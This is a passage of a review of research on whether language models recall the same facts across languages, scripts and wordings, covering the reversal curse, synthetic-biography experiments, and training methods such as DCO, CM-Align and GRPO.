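Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested whether script was the cause. They gave questions from ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, a similar test in 31 languages, to five open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They then fitted a regression to predict whether an answer was correct, controlling for differences between the models, the difficulty of each source language's questions, and how well each model could read the language of the question.

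With those factors held constant, a question in the same script as the source language was 12 points more likely to get a correct answer on ECLeKTic and 13 points more likely on MultiLoKo. Once the regression included script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family or were the same language. A model should therefore be about as likely to recall a fact from a Spanish source when asked in Indonesian as in Spanish, provided it reads both equally well, but less likely when asked in Japanese.

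The result is surprising because the models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question, and one would expect that to make their answers to different versions of a question more alike. Bandarkar and colleagues suspected that the models went wrong earlier, when identifying the person or place that a name in another script referred to. To test this, they started the model's chain of thought with a sentence giving the name in the source language. The control used the same sentence without the name.

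Supplying the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points across three models on questions in a different script, and by 0.5 points on the rest. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, the gap between the two kinds of question shrank from 6.6 points to 4.1. Failure to recognise names therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but more than half of it remained.

Some of the inconsistency between languages may come from the questions themselves. Obscure names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so translating a question about a Serbian monastery into Japanese may leave even a well-informed reader unsure which monastery it refers to. Bandarkar and colleagues accept that this could affect their regression but argue that it doesn't affect the experiment with names. The experiment seems vulnerable too, because supplying the original name would also clarify an ambiguous question. A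 better check would be to have speakers of the second language identify each name from the translated question alone, and to drop the questions where they fail.

### Training a model to be consistent

If inconsistency comes from poor access to facts a model has already learned, further training might reduce it without teaching the model anything new. Choi tried this with paraphrases by fine-tuning three small models to reword each question and check that the same option still fitted before answering. On general knowledge, all three varied less and became slightly more accurate, with Llama 3.1 8B's variation falling from 22 points to 16. On maths, Llama's variation fell from 26 points to 20, but its accuracy also fell, from 74% to 69%, and Mistral 7B varied slightly more.

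Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a transliterated name might originally have been. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on questions in non-Latin scripts rose from 15.1% to 16.3%. The gain is small, but the training used few examples and targeted only the interpretation of names.

*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of training methods. The researchers built a collection of 58,807 facts, each with a four-option question in 12 languages, and used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each. OLMo 2 had already learned mainly from English text, and Qwen 2.5 from a more multilingual mixture.

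Both models started with low accuracy. OLMo 2 was right on 47% of the questions in the nine languages with the most text and 38% in the other three (Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili). It chose the right answer in all 12 languages for only 1.7% of the facts, and the same wrong answer in all 12 for another 1.5%. Agreement across 12 languages is a strict test, though, since even a model with 95% accuracy in every language and independent errors would be right in all 12 on 54% of the facts.

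The researchers compared four methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately.
- **DCO** pushes the model to give the options similar probabilities in every language.
- **CM-Align** uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages.
- **GRPO** is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives rewards for them. The version here gives 1 point for each language with a correct answer, takes away half a point for an answer that isn't among the options, and adds a bonus point if all 12 are right. It scores each attempt against the model's attempts at the same fact in all the languages, so it concentrates the training on facts where the languages disagree.

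They measured accuracy and RankC on new PolyFact questions. They also used KLAR, a test where the model produces the answer itself instead of choosing from a list. KLAR covers seven of the languages used in training and ten others. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points. The accuracy figures are for the nine languages with the most text.

| Model and method | Accuracy | RankC | Free-form accuracy, trained languages | Free-form accuracy, other languages |
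|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2, before** | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5, before** | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
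| GRPO | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy the most in both models. In OLMo 2, it did so without making the model's answers more consistent across languages, as one would expect if the model improved in each language separately. DCO raised consistency the most. It more than doubled the share of facts that Qwen 2.5 got right in all 12 languages, from 5.3% to 11.8%. This improvement disappeared when Qwen 2.5 had to answer without a list of options. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mainly shifts probability between answers already available to the model, which doesn't help when the model has to produce the answer itself.

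CM-Align carried over best to free-form answers for OLMo 2, and GRPO did for Qwen 2.5. This may be because English is a good standard for a model whose factual knowledge is mostly in English, but a less useful one for a multilingual model. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only one model of each kind.

GRPO was designed to improve consistency but had only a small effect on it. RankC didn't improve in OLMo 2 and rose by only 1.6 points in Qwen 2.5. The large free-form gains are in accuracy and don't show that answers came to agree across languages. After GRPO, OLMo 2's free-form accuracy rose from 9.8% to 15.2% in Chinese and from 62.9% to about 74% in English. The gap between the two languages therefore widened from 53 to about 58 percentage points, which lowered the highest possible agreement between their answers from 47% to about 42%. von Rad and colleagues describe gains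 like these as narrowing the spread between languages, because the weak languages improved by a larger proportion.

Most of the difference between a RankC of 57 or 62 and the 25% that Qi and colleagues found for BLOOM-3b comes from the number of answer options. On the 53-language version of their questions, with about ten candidates each, OLMo 2 scored 37 and Qwen 2.5 scored 44. These models are more consistent than BLOOM-3b was, but by less than comparing scores across the two tests would suggest.

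In the same study, von Rad and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of continuing ordinary next-token training on 235 million tokens of translated talks, with the different language versions side by side. This made OLMo 2 slightly more consistent, raising its RankC by 1.3 points, and left its multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged. But its free-form accuracy in the trained languages fell by 7.5 points, and Qwen 2.5's fell by 8.8. The researchers think the talks disrupted how the models produce answers without erasing the facts. That explanation fits OLMo 2, which could still pick the right answer from a list, better than it fits Qwen 2.5, whose multiple-choice accuracy also fell, by 5.2 points in the languages with the most text.

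## Does a fact learned in one wording come out in another?

When a deployed model answers a reworded question correctly, it may have learned the fact from a differently worded sentence, or its training data may have contained something close to the new question. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by inventing facts, as Gaber and colleagues did, and can then vary how many wordings of each fact the training text contains. In these experiments, a model could memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Varying the wording in training largely solves this problem but does not help when the question reverses the order in which the training text presented the fact.

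### A hundred thousand invented biographies

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023). They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In one biography, the first sentence gives Anya Briar Forger's birth date, October 2, 1996, and a later sentence gives her employer, Meta Platforms.

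Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model the question format, but the answers to the test had to come from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model read each one about 540 times and could predict the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy rose when the biographies varied:

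| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The training settings were the same in every row, so the gains seem to come from variety and not from extra training.

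Their explanation is that sentence order affects where the model stores each fact. In a fixed-order biography, the model has already read the name, birth date, birth city, university and subject when it reaches the employer. It can predict the employer from any combination of these, so it need not rely on the name. But a question about Anya Forger's employer supplies only her name. Shuffling the sentences sometimes puts the employer first, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

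To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal state. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost perfect before the text mentioned any of the six details. The results for birth dates also fit the explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name in the fixed-order biographies, and the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about it, compared with an average of about 5% for the other five details.

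A model can answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording if it has seen similar facts in several. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them, accuracy for the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, with a single biography each. Real corpora contain many well-documented people and many questions with answers, so the 9.7% figure probably understates how well a commercial model can use a fact it has seen in one wording.

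Later work also limits the claim that fine-tuning cannot make a fact retrievable once a model has memorised it. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had eight language models memorise pairs of names and facts joined by a meaningless token. After fine-tuning on a small set of ordinary prompts, the models could retrieve memorised facts when asked meaningful questions. This seems compatible with the storage explanation, because the pairs contained no other details the models could use in place of the name.

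With the 2023 result in mind, Gaber and colleagues generated 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language for their bilingual experiments. A lack of varied wording is therefore unlikely to explain the failures in their tests.

### Repetition, paraphrase and forgetting

Those models had been trained only on the biographies. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, instead studied models already trained on ordinary text. They resumed training OLMo, an open model, from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and a third group appeared once.

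After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a phrase from the passage, such as "Zorgon's leadership". They measured it in the original sentence, in a paraphrase, and in a new sentence that combined information from several parts of the passage.

The phrase became more probable after each exposure, then less probable until the next one. The gain was largest in the original sentence and smallest in the sentence that combined information. At first, repeating identical text produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, even when the test sentence was a paraphrase. But the gains from identical text faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached similar levels. After training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on the reworded sentence as on the original.

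Seeing a fact in one wording therefore helped with another wording here, though it barely helped with most details in the biographies. OLMo had already processed at least 170 billion tokens of varied text, which may have taught it how paraphrases relate. The test was also easier, because the reworded sentence about Zorgon still mentions Mars and its sub-planets, and a phrase can become more probable without becoming the model's answer to a question.

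Chang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models forget more slowly when they learn from paraphrases. They measure forgetting with a decay constant, which is higher when a model loses its gains faster. On reworded sentences, the version of OLMo saved after about 170 billion tokens had a constant of 0.24 after identical repetition and 0.20 after paraphrases. For the version saved at 1.5 trillion tokens, both were 0.21. On sentences that combined information, this later version forgot faster after paraphrases, with a constant of 0.19 compared with 0.16 after identical repetition.

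### Does having seen a sentence help?

If gains fade this quickly, a model should retain little from most sentences it sees once in training. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) compared about 1,400 sentences from medical abstracts in the Pile, a public training corpus, with sentences from abstracts published too late to be in the models' training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write five paraphrases of each. Seven models, six of them trained on the Pile, then classified each sentence as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

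The models were no more consistent when paraphrasing changed sentences from their training data than when it changed unseen ones. This is weak evidence about learned facts. The six models trained on the Pile scored between 17.5% and 25.1%, about what guessing among four options would give. Most of them gave the options nearly equal probabilities, so their preferences were largely noise and could hardly have been consistent for either set of sentences. The task also supplied the sentence in the prompt, so the models did not have to recall it.

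In a second test, closer to the question of wording, the researchers asked about a sentence's content and offered the original sentence and paraphrases of it as possible answers, all of them correct. The models trained on the Pile chose the original 24.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They showed no preference for the wording in their training data, but they may never have memorised it. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite earlier findings that reliable memorisation takes over 100 exact repetitions, and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models never learned a pattern or failed to recall it.

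### The reversal curse

"Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington" are true in the same circumstances. A model that has learned the fact stated in the first sentence should be able to answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on such facts in one order usually could not answer questions in the other order.

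"The Reversal Curse" describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts that each paired a name with a description. Thirty facts gave the name first and 30 gave the description first, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. When the training text gave the description first, the model named the right person in 96.7% of its answers to new questions that also gave the description. When the text gave the name first, the model produced the right description in 50.0% of its answers to new questions that gave the name, partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly. In both groups, accuracy was close to zero on questions in the opposite order. After training on name-first text, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set when the question gave the description.

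The model had also trained on other facts in both orders, which might have taught it that such sentences are reversible, but this didn't help. Models can, however, infer the reversed fact when the original sentence is in the prompt.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that next-token training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A but never for predicting A after B. In the biographies, too, the model learned to produce a detail from whatever came before it. Paraphrases help when they change what comes before the fact, but Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases always kept the name and description in the same order.

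The same study tested GPT-4 on real facts about 1,000 celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the name of a parent it had identified, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and the model may have declined some questions to protect people's privacy. Llama-1 models that had not been trained as assistants showed a similar gap, so privacy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

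### Can training remove the curse?

Changing the training task can help a lot. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

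Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined why such methods work. In their simplest test, a model learned 20 kinds of relation between 1,000 invented entities. It saw every fact in both directions except for 200, which it saw in only one. After ordinary next-token training, the model still answered almost none of those 200 correctly in the reverse direction.

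They then placed a copy of each sentence with some words hidden before the full sentence, so that the model learned to fill the gaps. This raised accuracy to 99.5% in the simplest test, 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When the hidden words never included the answer to the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% in all three tests. The method seems to work by training the model on the reverse prediction. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found little sign that a model trained this way stores a single fact that it can use in both directions.

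When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models to fill in hidden words in the biographies, the models still struggled with details such as universities and employers. A model can often guess a hidden word from the rest of the same name, such as "Bellevue" from "WA", without linking either word to the person.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that ordinary next-token models, even those with one layer, can learn to reverse facts if researchers add regularising data. If that holds for large models and natural text, the reversal curse would depend on the training data as well as the training task.

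### Stored but out of reach

A wrong answer can mean that a model never stored a fact or that the question failed to retrieve it. The biography experiments could separate these cases because the researchers controlled the training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used a behavioural test for commercial models instead. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, 13 models were given the passage leading up to it, typically about 100 words. Each model had to complete the last sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either task in most of its eight attempts.

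A fact counted as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it without the passage, two differently worded questions in the original direction and two in reverse. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while failed recall caused a growing share of the remaining errors.

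The definitions exaggerate the gap, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes four. If a model passed each test on 90% of the facts, and its results were independent, it would appear to store 99% of them and know only 66%. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the true effect is smaller. Combining four tests also doesn't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed on about 17% of its stored facts even when the questions followed the original direction. The passage may also help a strong model guess a fact it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

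Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group, but only 63.3% in the second.

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's text with more natural versions, and none of 104 statistical tests found a significant effect of wording. This fits the biography experiments, since Wikipedia's facts often appear elsewhere in other words. But the tests compared the distributions of scores, so they could miss cases where a model answered some questions correctly only in the first wording and others only in the second.

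GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The answer options may instead let the model avoid the reversed direction. If the question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is an option, the model may get from Oasis to the Boardwalk using only the original direction.

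When models designed for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps with retrieval, though models have probably also stored more related facts about the subjects of the stored facts, which would make those answers easier to work out. For GPT-5, reasoning reduced the gap between original and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. The model may be listing possible answers, as the multiple-choice test does, and checking each in the direction it learned.

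## Is a fact taught in one language known in the other?

Training a model on varied wordings of an invented fact in one language usually made the fact usable in a new wording. Translation is a larger change than rewording, because an English sentence and its Arabic translation may have no tokens in common. In small models trained on equal amounts of two languages, teaching a fact in one language had almost no effect on answers in the other. Models trained on real corpora seem to transfer some facts between languages, mostly ones that are very common in English. Researchers disagree about whether larger models do this better.

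### What is a foreign exposure worth?

Gaber and colleagues wrote 64 templates for facts about subjects such as companies, podcasts and tools, and had a language model invent 32 facts for each, for a total of 2,048. One is that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks. A training document is typically about 20 tokens long, and one about this fact might recommend adding a little Arqous to soups and stews. Each fact has five test questions in each language, such as whether the spice comes from celery, carrots, parsley or spinach. The researchers spelled the invented names in each language's script, so even the names share no tokens across languages.

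One of the 16 groups of facts appears 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English, so any knowledge of it in English has to come from the Arabic text. To use all the groups at once, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

*accuracy* = α + β₁*N*₁ + β₂*N*₂ + *error*

Here *N*₁ is the number of times the fact appeared in the language of the question and *N*₂ the number of times it appeared in the other language. The slope β₁ is the accuracy gained per native exposure, and β₂ is the accuracy gained per foreign exposure. The score, called CL_eq, is their ratio as a percentage:

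CL_eq = 100 × β₂ / β₁

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the language of the question, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all. At 1%, reading a fact a hundred times in the other language helps as much as reading it once in the language of the question, if every reading adds the same amount. The score is a ratio, so it doesn't rise merely because a model learns all facts more easily.

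For English questions in the English–Arabic model, the fitted line rises 49 percentage points with 1,000 English exposures and 0.3 points with 1,000 Arabic ones, which gives a score of 0.64%. Averaging this with the score for the opposite direction gives 0.9%. This model had 360 million weights and trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, half in each language. An English–Russian model of the same size scored 1.9%, and an English–Arabic model with 7 billion weights, trained on about 140 billion tokens, scored 5.9%.

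These estimates are noisy. When Gaber and colleagues resampled the facts, the 95% interval for the small English–Arabic model ran from −5.5% to 7.4%, which is compatible with no transfer or with a few per cent. Some scores fall slightly below zero, probably because of noise rather than because training on a fact in another language does harm.

Training on both halves of the corpus did improve prediction. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprisal, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. A model trained only on the English half had a perplexity of 20.5 on English text. Adding the Arabic half lowered this to 19.5, and adding Russian lowered it to 19.0. The model evidently learned something from the other language that helped it predict English, but the invented facts did not carry over.

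Gaber and colleagues then tried two existing remedies. The first, code-switching, replaces random words in the training text with their translations, so that both languages occur in one document. The second adds a penalty when the model's internal states for matching English and Arabic passages differ. The best scores from several settings of each were 2.2% and 2.5%, which are indistinguishable from 0.9% given the noise.

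### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, word order, script and vocabulary, any of which could explain the low score. The cloned languages differ only in vocabulary, because each token has a twin in the other copy that is identical except for its number.

With half of the training text in each copy, CL_eq was −2.6%. A model with 7 billion weights did no better, at −1.5%. When both copies had the same corpus apart from the invented facts, CL_eq was −0.1%. Separate tokens were therefore enough to stop facts from transferring between two otherwise identical languages.

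The way the model is trained makes this result less strange. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training (960 numbers per token in the small model). At the start, the embeddings of "bicycle" in the two copies of English are unrelated random lists. The copies never appear in the same document, so next-token training doesn't directly reward the model for making the lists alike. The model can learn to predict the next token just as well by learning each copy separately.

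The researchers next forced each pair of twins to share part of their embeddings. They also tried giving each pair identical starting embeddings and letting training change them freely.

| Relation between the two copies | CL_eq |
|---|---|
| Separate embeddings | −2.6% |
| Separate embeddings, same corpus | −0.1% |
| 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6% |
| 50% shared | 82.7% |
| 90% shared | 95.8% |
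| 99.9% shared | 99.0% |
| Identical at the start, then free | 78.6% |
| Identical at the start, then free, same corpus | 84.6% |

Transfer goes from weak to strong somewhere between 20% and 50%, but with no settings in between, it is hard to say how abrupt the change is. The scores near 100% show that the measure can reach its maximum when the copies share their tokens.

The models' learned embeddings are consistent with this. In the model with separate embeddings, the average similarity between twins was 0.012, where 0 is the level for randomly paired tokens and 1 means identical. Yet tokens close together in one copy tended to be close together in the other. Gaber and colleagues used 80% of the tokens to fit a linear transformation from one copy's embeddings to the other's. On the remaining 20%, it raised the similarity between twins to 0.56.

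The model had learned the same arrangement of words twice without connecting the two, as though two separately trained English models shared one set of weights. Its two halves were no more alike in overall structure than the embeddings of models from different training runs.

Twins that started out identical had a similarity of 0.939 at the end of training. Gaber and colleagues conclude that training works against the initial alignment. The drift is small for such a strong conclusion, but exposure to a fact in the other language also lost about a fifth of its value.

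Sharing a few tokens completely worked better than sharing a small part of every token. The score was 43.1% when the copies shared the most frequent 0.5% of their vocabulary, which covers 29% of running text, and 59.9% when they shared 2%, which covers half of the text. How often the shared tokens occur matters as well as how many there are. Of two models that each shared 8% of the vocabulary, the one whose shared tokens covered 69% of the text scored 66.9%, while the one with 47% coverage scored 51.7%.

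### Does an unequal mix of languages help?

All of these models were trained on equal amounts of each language, while real corpora are often mostly English. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* that this imbalance makes a large difference for cloned languages.

The experiments used models with 85 million weights, trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. When the text was split equally between the two copies, the copies interfered with each other. The model's perplexity was 26.1 on each copy, compared with 25.3 for a model trained on one copy's half alone. With 90% of the text in one copy and 10% in the other, perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that 10% alone. A model trained only on the rarer copy would have needed about twice as much text to do as well.

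The average cosine similarity between twin embeddings was 0.02 with the equal split, much as in the later experiment, and 0.28 with the unequal one. Twin sentences also produced more similar weight updates during training, with a similarity of 0.53 for the unequal split and 0.07 for the equal one, so learning from a sentence in one copy was more likely to help with the other.

Uneven mixing helped even when the model saw equal amounts of both copies overall. Schäfer and colleagues trained one model on 90% of the first copy and 10% of the second, then reversed the proportions halfway through. With three times the usual amount of text, this model reached perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3 on the two copies, while a model trained on a constant equal mix reached 22.2 on both.

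Given these results, the −2.6% shows only that separate tokens block the transfer of facts between clones in an equal mix. They may not block it in a mix dominated by one copy. Schäfer and colleagues measured perplexity and performance after fine-tuning, not recall of facts, and a model can improve in perplexity without sharing facts, as the English–Arabic model did. But the rise in embedding similarity makes some transfer plausible, because the cloned models that did transfer facts all had similar embeddings for twins.

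It is uncertain whether any of this applies to real languages. In a training mix of 90% English and 10% French, the French text had the same effect as 1.05 times as much French alone when the languages had separate vocabularies, and 1.27 times as much when they shared the subwords they have in common. The benefit disappeared with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues also did not find that the unequal mix made the model's internal representations of English and French more alike.

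### Writing Arabic in English tokens

If separate tokens are the obstacle between Arabic and English, removing them should help. Gaber and colleagues removed them with word-wise translation, which replaces each Arabic word with an English one but keeps the Arabic grammar and word order. One of their Arabic sentences becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". Their dictionary covered 99.7% of the words in the corpus, and they transliterated the rest letter by letter. When two Arabic words have the same English translation, the method adds a number to one of the translations, as in "dog" and "dog1", so a program can always recover the original Arabic.

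| Languages and model size | CL_eq, original script | CL_eq, word-wise translation |
|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million weights | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English–Arabic, 7 billion weights | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English–Russian, 360 million weights | 1.9% | 23.3% |

To test whether these gains could be due to the choice of facts, the researchers resampled the facts and scored both models on each new sample. The 95% interval for the gain was 7.5 to 16.1 points for the small Arabic model and 1.8 to 11.4 for the large one. English perplexity also improved, from 19.5 to 18.7 in the small model. This happened even though the converted text was about 30% longer, so the same number of tokens covered roughly 23% fewer Arabic documents.

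Three control experiments showed that sharing tokens helps only when the tokens have the same meaning in both languages. Shuffling the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English word, reduced the Arabic score from 12.6% to 3.0% and the Russian score from 23.3% to 3.6%. Transliterating every Arabic word into Latin letters gave a score of −0.3%. In the last control, two copies of English used the same token numbers, but each number stood for a different piece of text in each copy. The score was −2.6%, the same as with separate tokens.

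Gaber and colleagues call separate tokens a root cause of the barrier and say that linguistic differences merely dampen transfer. The evidence supports the first claim well for languages mixed in equal amounts. The second claim seems too strong. Clones that share all their tokens score 100% by definition, but Arabic written in English tokens recovers only about an eighth of the value of a native exposure.

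Several partial remedies also worked far better for clones than for real languages:

| Remedy | Two copies of English | English and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Code-switching in 60% of documents | 71.8% | at most 2.2% |
| Half of each embedding shared | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| The same 8% of the vocabulary shared | 51.7% | 1.6% |

In the Arabic column, Arabic words translated word by word share embeddings with the matching English tokens. Something besides tokens must account for the difference between the columns. Word order, grammar and words with no exact equivalent are obvious candidates.

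The invented names may be another explanation. A dictionary compiled from ordinary text is unlikely to contain them, so the program would have had to transliterate them. A name transliterated into Arabic script and back into Latin letters will often have lost its vowels, and the model then has to recognise an unfamiliar spelling. This could also help explain the higher Russian score, since written Russian includes its vowels and written Arabic omits many. But names can't explain everything, because word-wise translation scored only 8.7% on a second set of 2,048 facts, about people with common names.

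Transfer was also stronger from Arabic to English than from English to Arabic. For English questions, an exposure to a fact in Arabic counted for 17.9% as much as one in English, while the reverse figure for Arabic questions was 7.3%. Gaber and colleagues point out that every token in the converted Arabic also occurs in English, while much English vocabulary never occurs as the translation of an Arabic word.

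### Counting exposures on a curve

CL_eq assumes that each exposure adds the same amount of accuracy. In fact, accuracy rises steeply over the first few hundred exposures and levels off at around 1,000. A straight line fits this badly. For English questions in the English–Arabic model, it predicts 49% accuracy on facts the model never saw, whereas a model trained only on English started at about 34%. Gaber and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve:

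*accuracy* = *a* ln(*N*₁ + *kN*₂ + 1) + *b*

Here *k* is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth. The curve fitted the data better, but it lowered the figure for word-wise translation from 12.6% to 0.49%, and the figure for ordinary Arabic from 0.9% to 0.15%.

The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. At a *k* of 0.49%, 1,000 Arabic exposures have about the same effect as five English ones, but on a logarithmic curve the first five exposures already provide a quarter of the gain from 1,000. Fitting a straight line to the accuracies this curve predicts for the 16 combinations of exposures gives a slope ratio of about 11%, close to the published 12.6%. CL_eq is therefore a fair summary of how much accuracy foreign text adds in this experiment compared with native text, but a poor guide to how many foreign exposures can replace a native one. According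 to the curve, it takes about 200, even after word-wise translation.

Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because *a*, *b* and *k* can compensate for one another in the curve, which makes *k* unreliable. One result supports their concern. When clones shared 99.9% of their embeddings, *k* should have been close to 100%, but the curve gave 87.7%. With both methods, word-wise translation does better than the original script, and sharing nearly all of the embeddings does better than starting with identical ones.

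The experiments also use simple facts that pair a name with an attribute, which may not represent knowledge that takes several sentences to explain. Each condition is a single training run, so the intervals do not include variation between seeds. The machine-translated Arabic may follow English grammar more closely than real Arabic does, but that should make transfer easier, so it can't explain the low Arabic score. The Russian text led to the same conclusions.

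### Following real facts through training

Researchers can count exactly how often an invented fact appears in training, but some facts in a real corpus appear hundreds of thousands of times. For those facts, researchers have to trace the model's answers back to the training text.

In an early study, *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) tested multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 103 languages. They looked for facts that the model could complete in a language whose Wikipedia never mentioned the subject and the answer in the same passage. They found many, for instance in Afrikaans and Albanian, but most were easy to guess from the names, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D or that the native language of someone called Go Hyeon-jeong is Korean. A few harder ones remained in some languages, such as which network first broadcast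 the programme *Crime & Punishment*. Zhao and colleagues concluded that facts do transfer between languages, but only to a limited extent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo-7B. The model's training corpus is public and mostly English, and its developers saved copies of the model throughout training. They estimated how often a fact appeared in a language by counting the documents that contained both its subject and its answer in that language's spelling.

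Frequency was by far the best predictor of recall. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. The correlation was equally strong after only 125 billion tokens. The model learned most of its facts early. It answered about 80% of the English questions correctly after about 209 billion tokens and improved little after that.

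To find transfer, Liu and colleagues first chose the frequency threshold for each language that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. They then examined the exceptions below the threshold, which were facts that the model still recalled. English had 7 exceptions, while every other language had between 134 and 384. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the non-English exceptions to transfer from English. These exceptions were most common for questions with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. Languages written in the Latin alphabet had exceptions for more kinds of facts, including people's citizenship.

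Some of these exceptions are probably not due to transfer. The thresholds are high in several languages, at 3,485 documents for Arabic and 3,068 for Turkish. A fact could appear in 3,000 Arabic documents and still count as rare, and a model could well learn it directly. Questions about continents are also easier to guess than most. But the model's internal representations of these exceptions were closer to their English counterparts than those of the rare facts it got wrong, as one would expect if English had helped.

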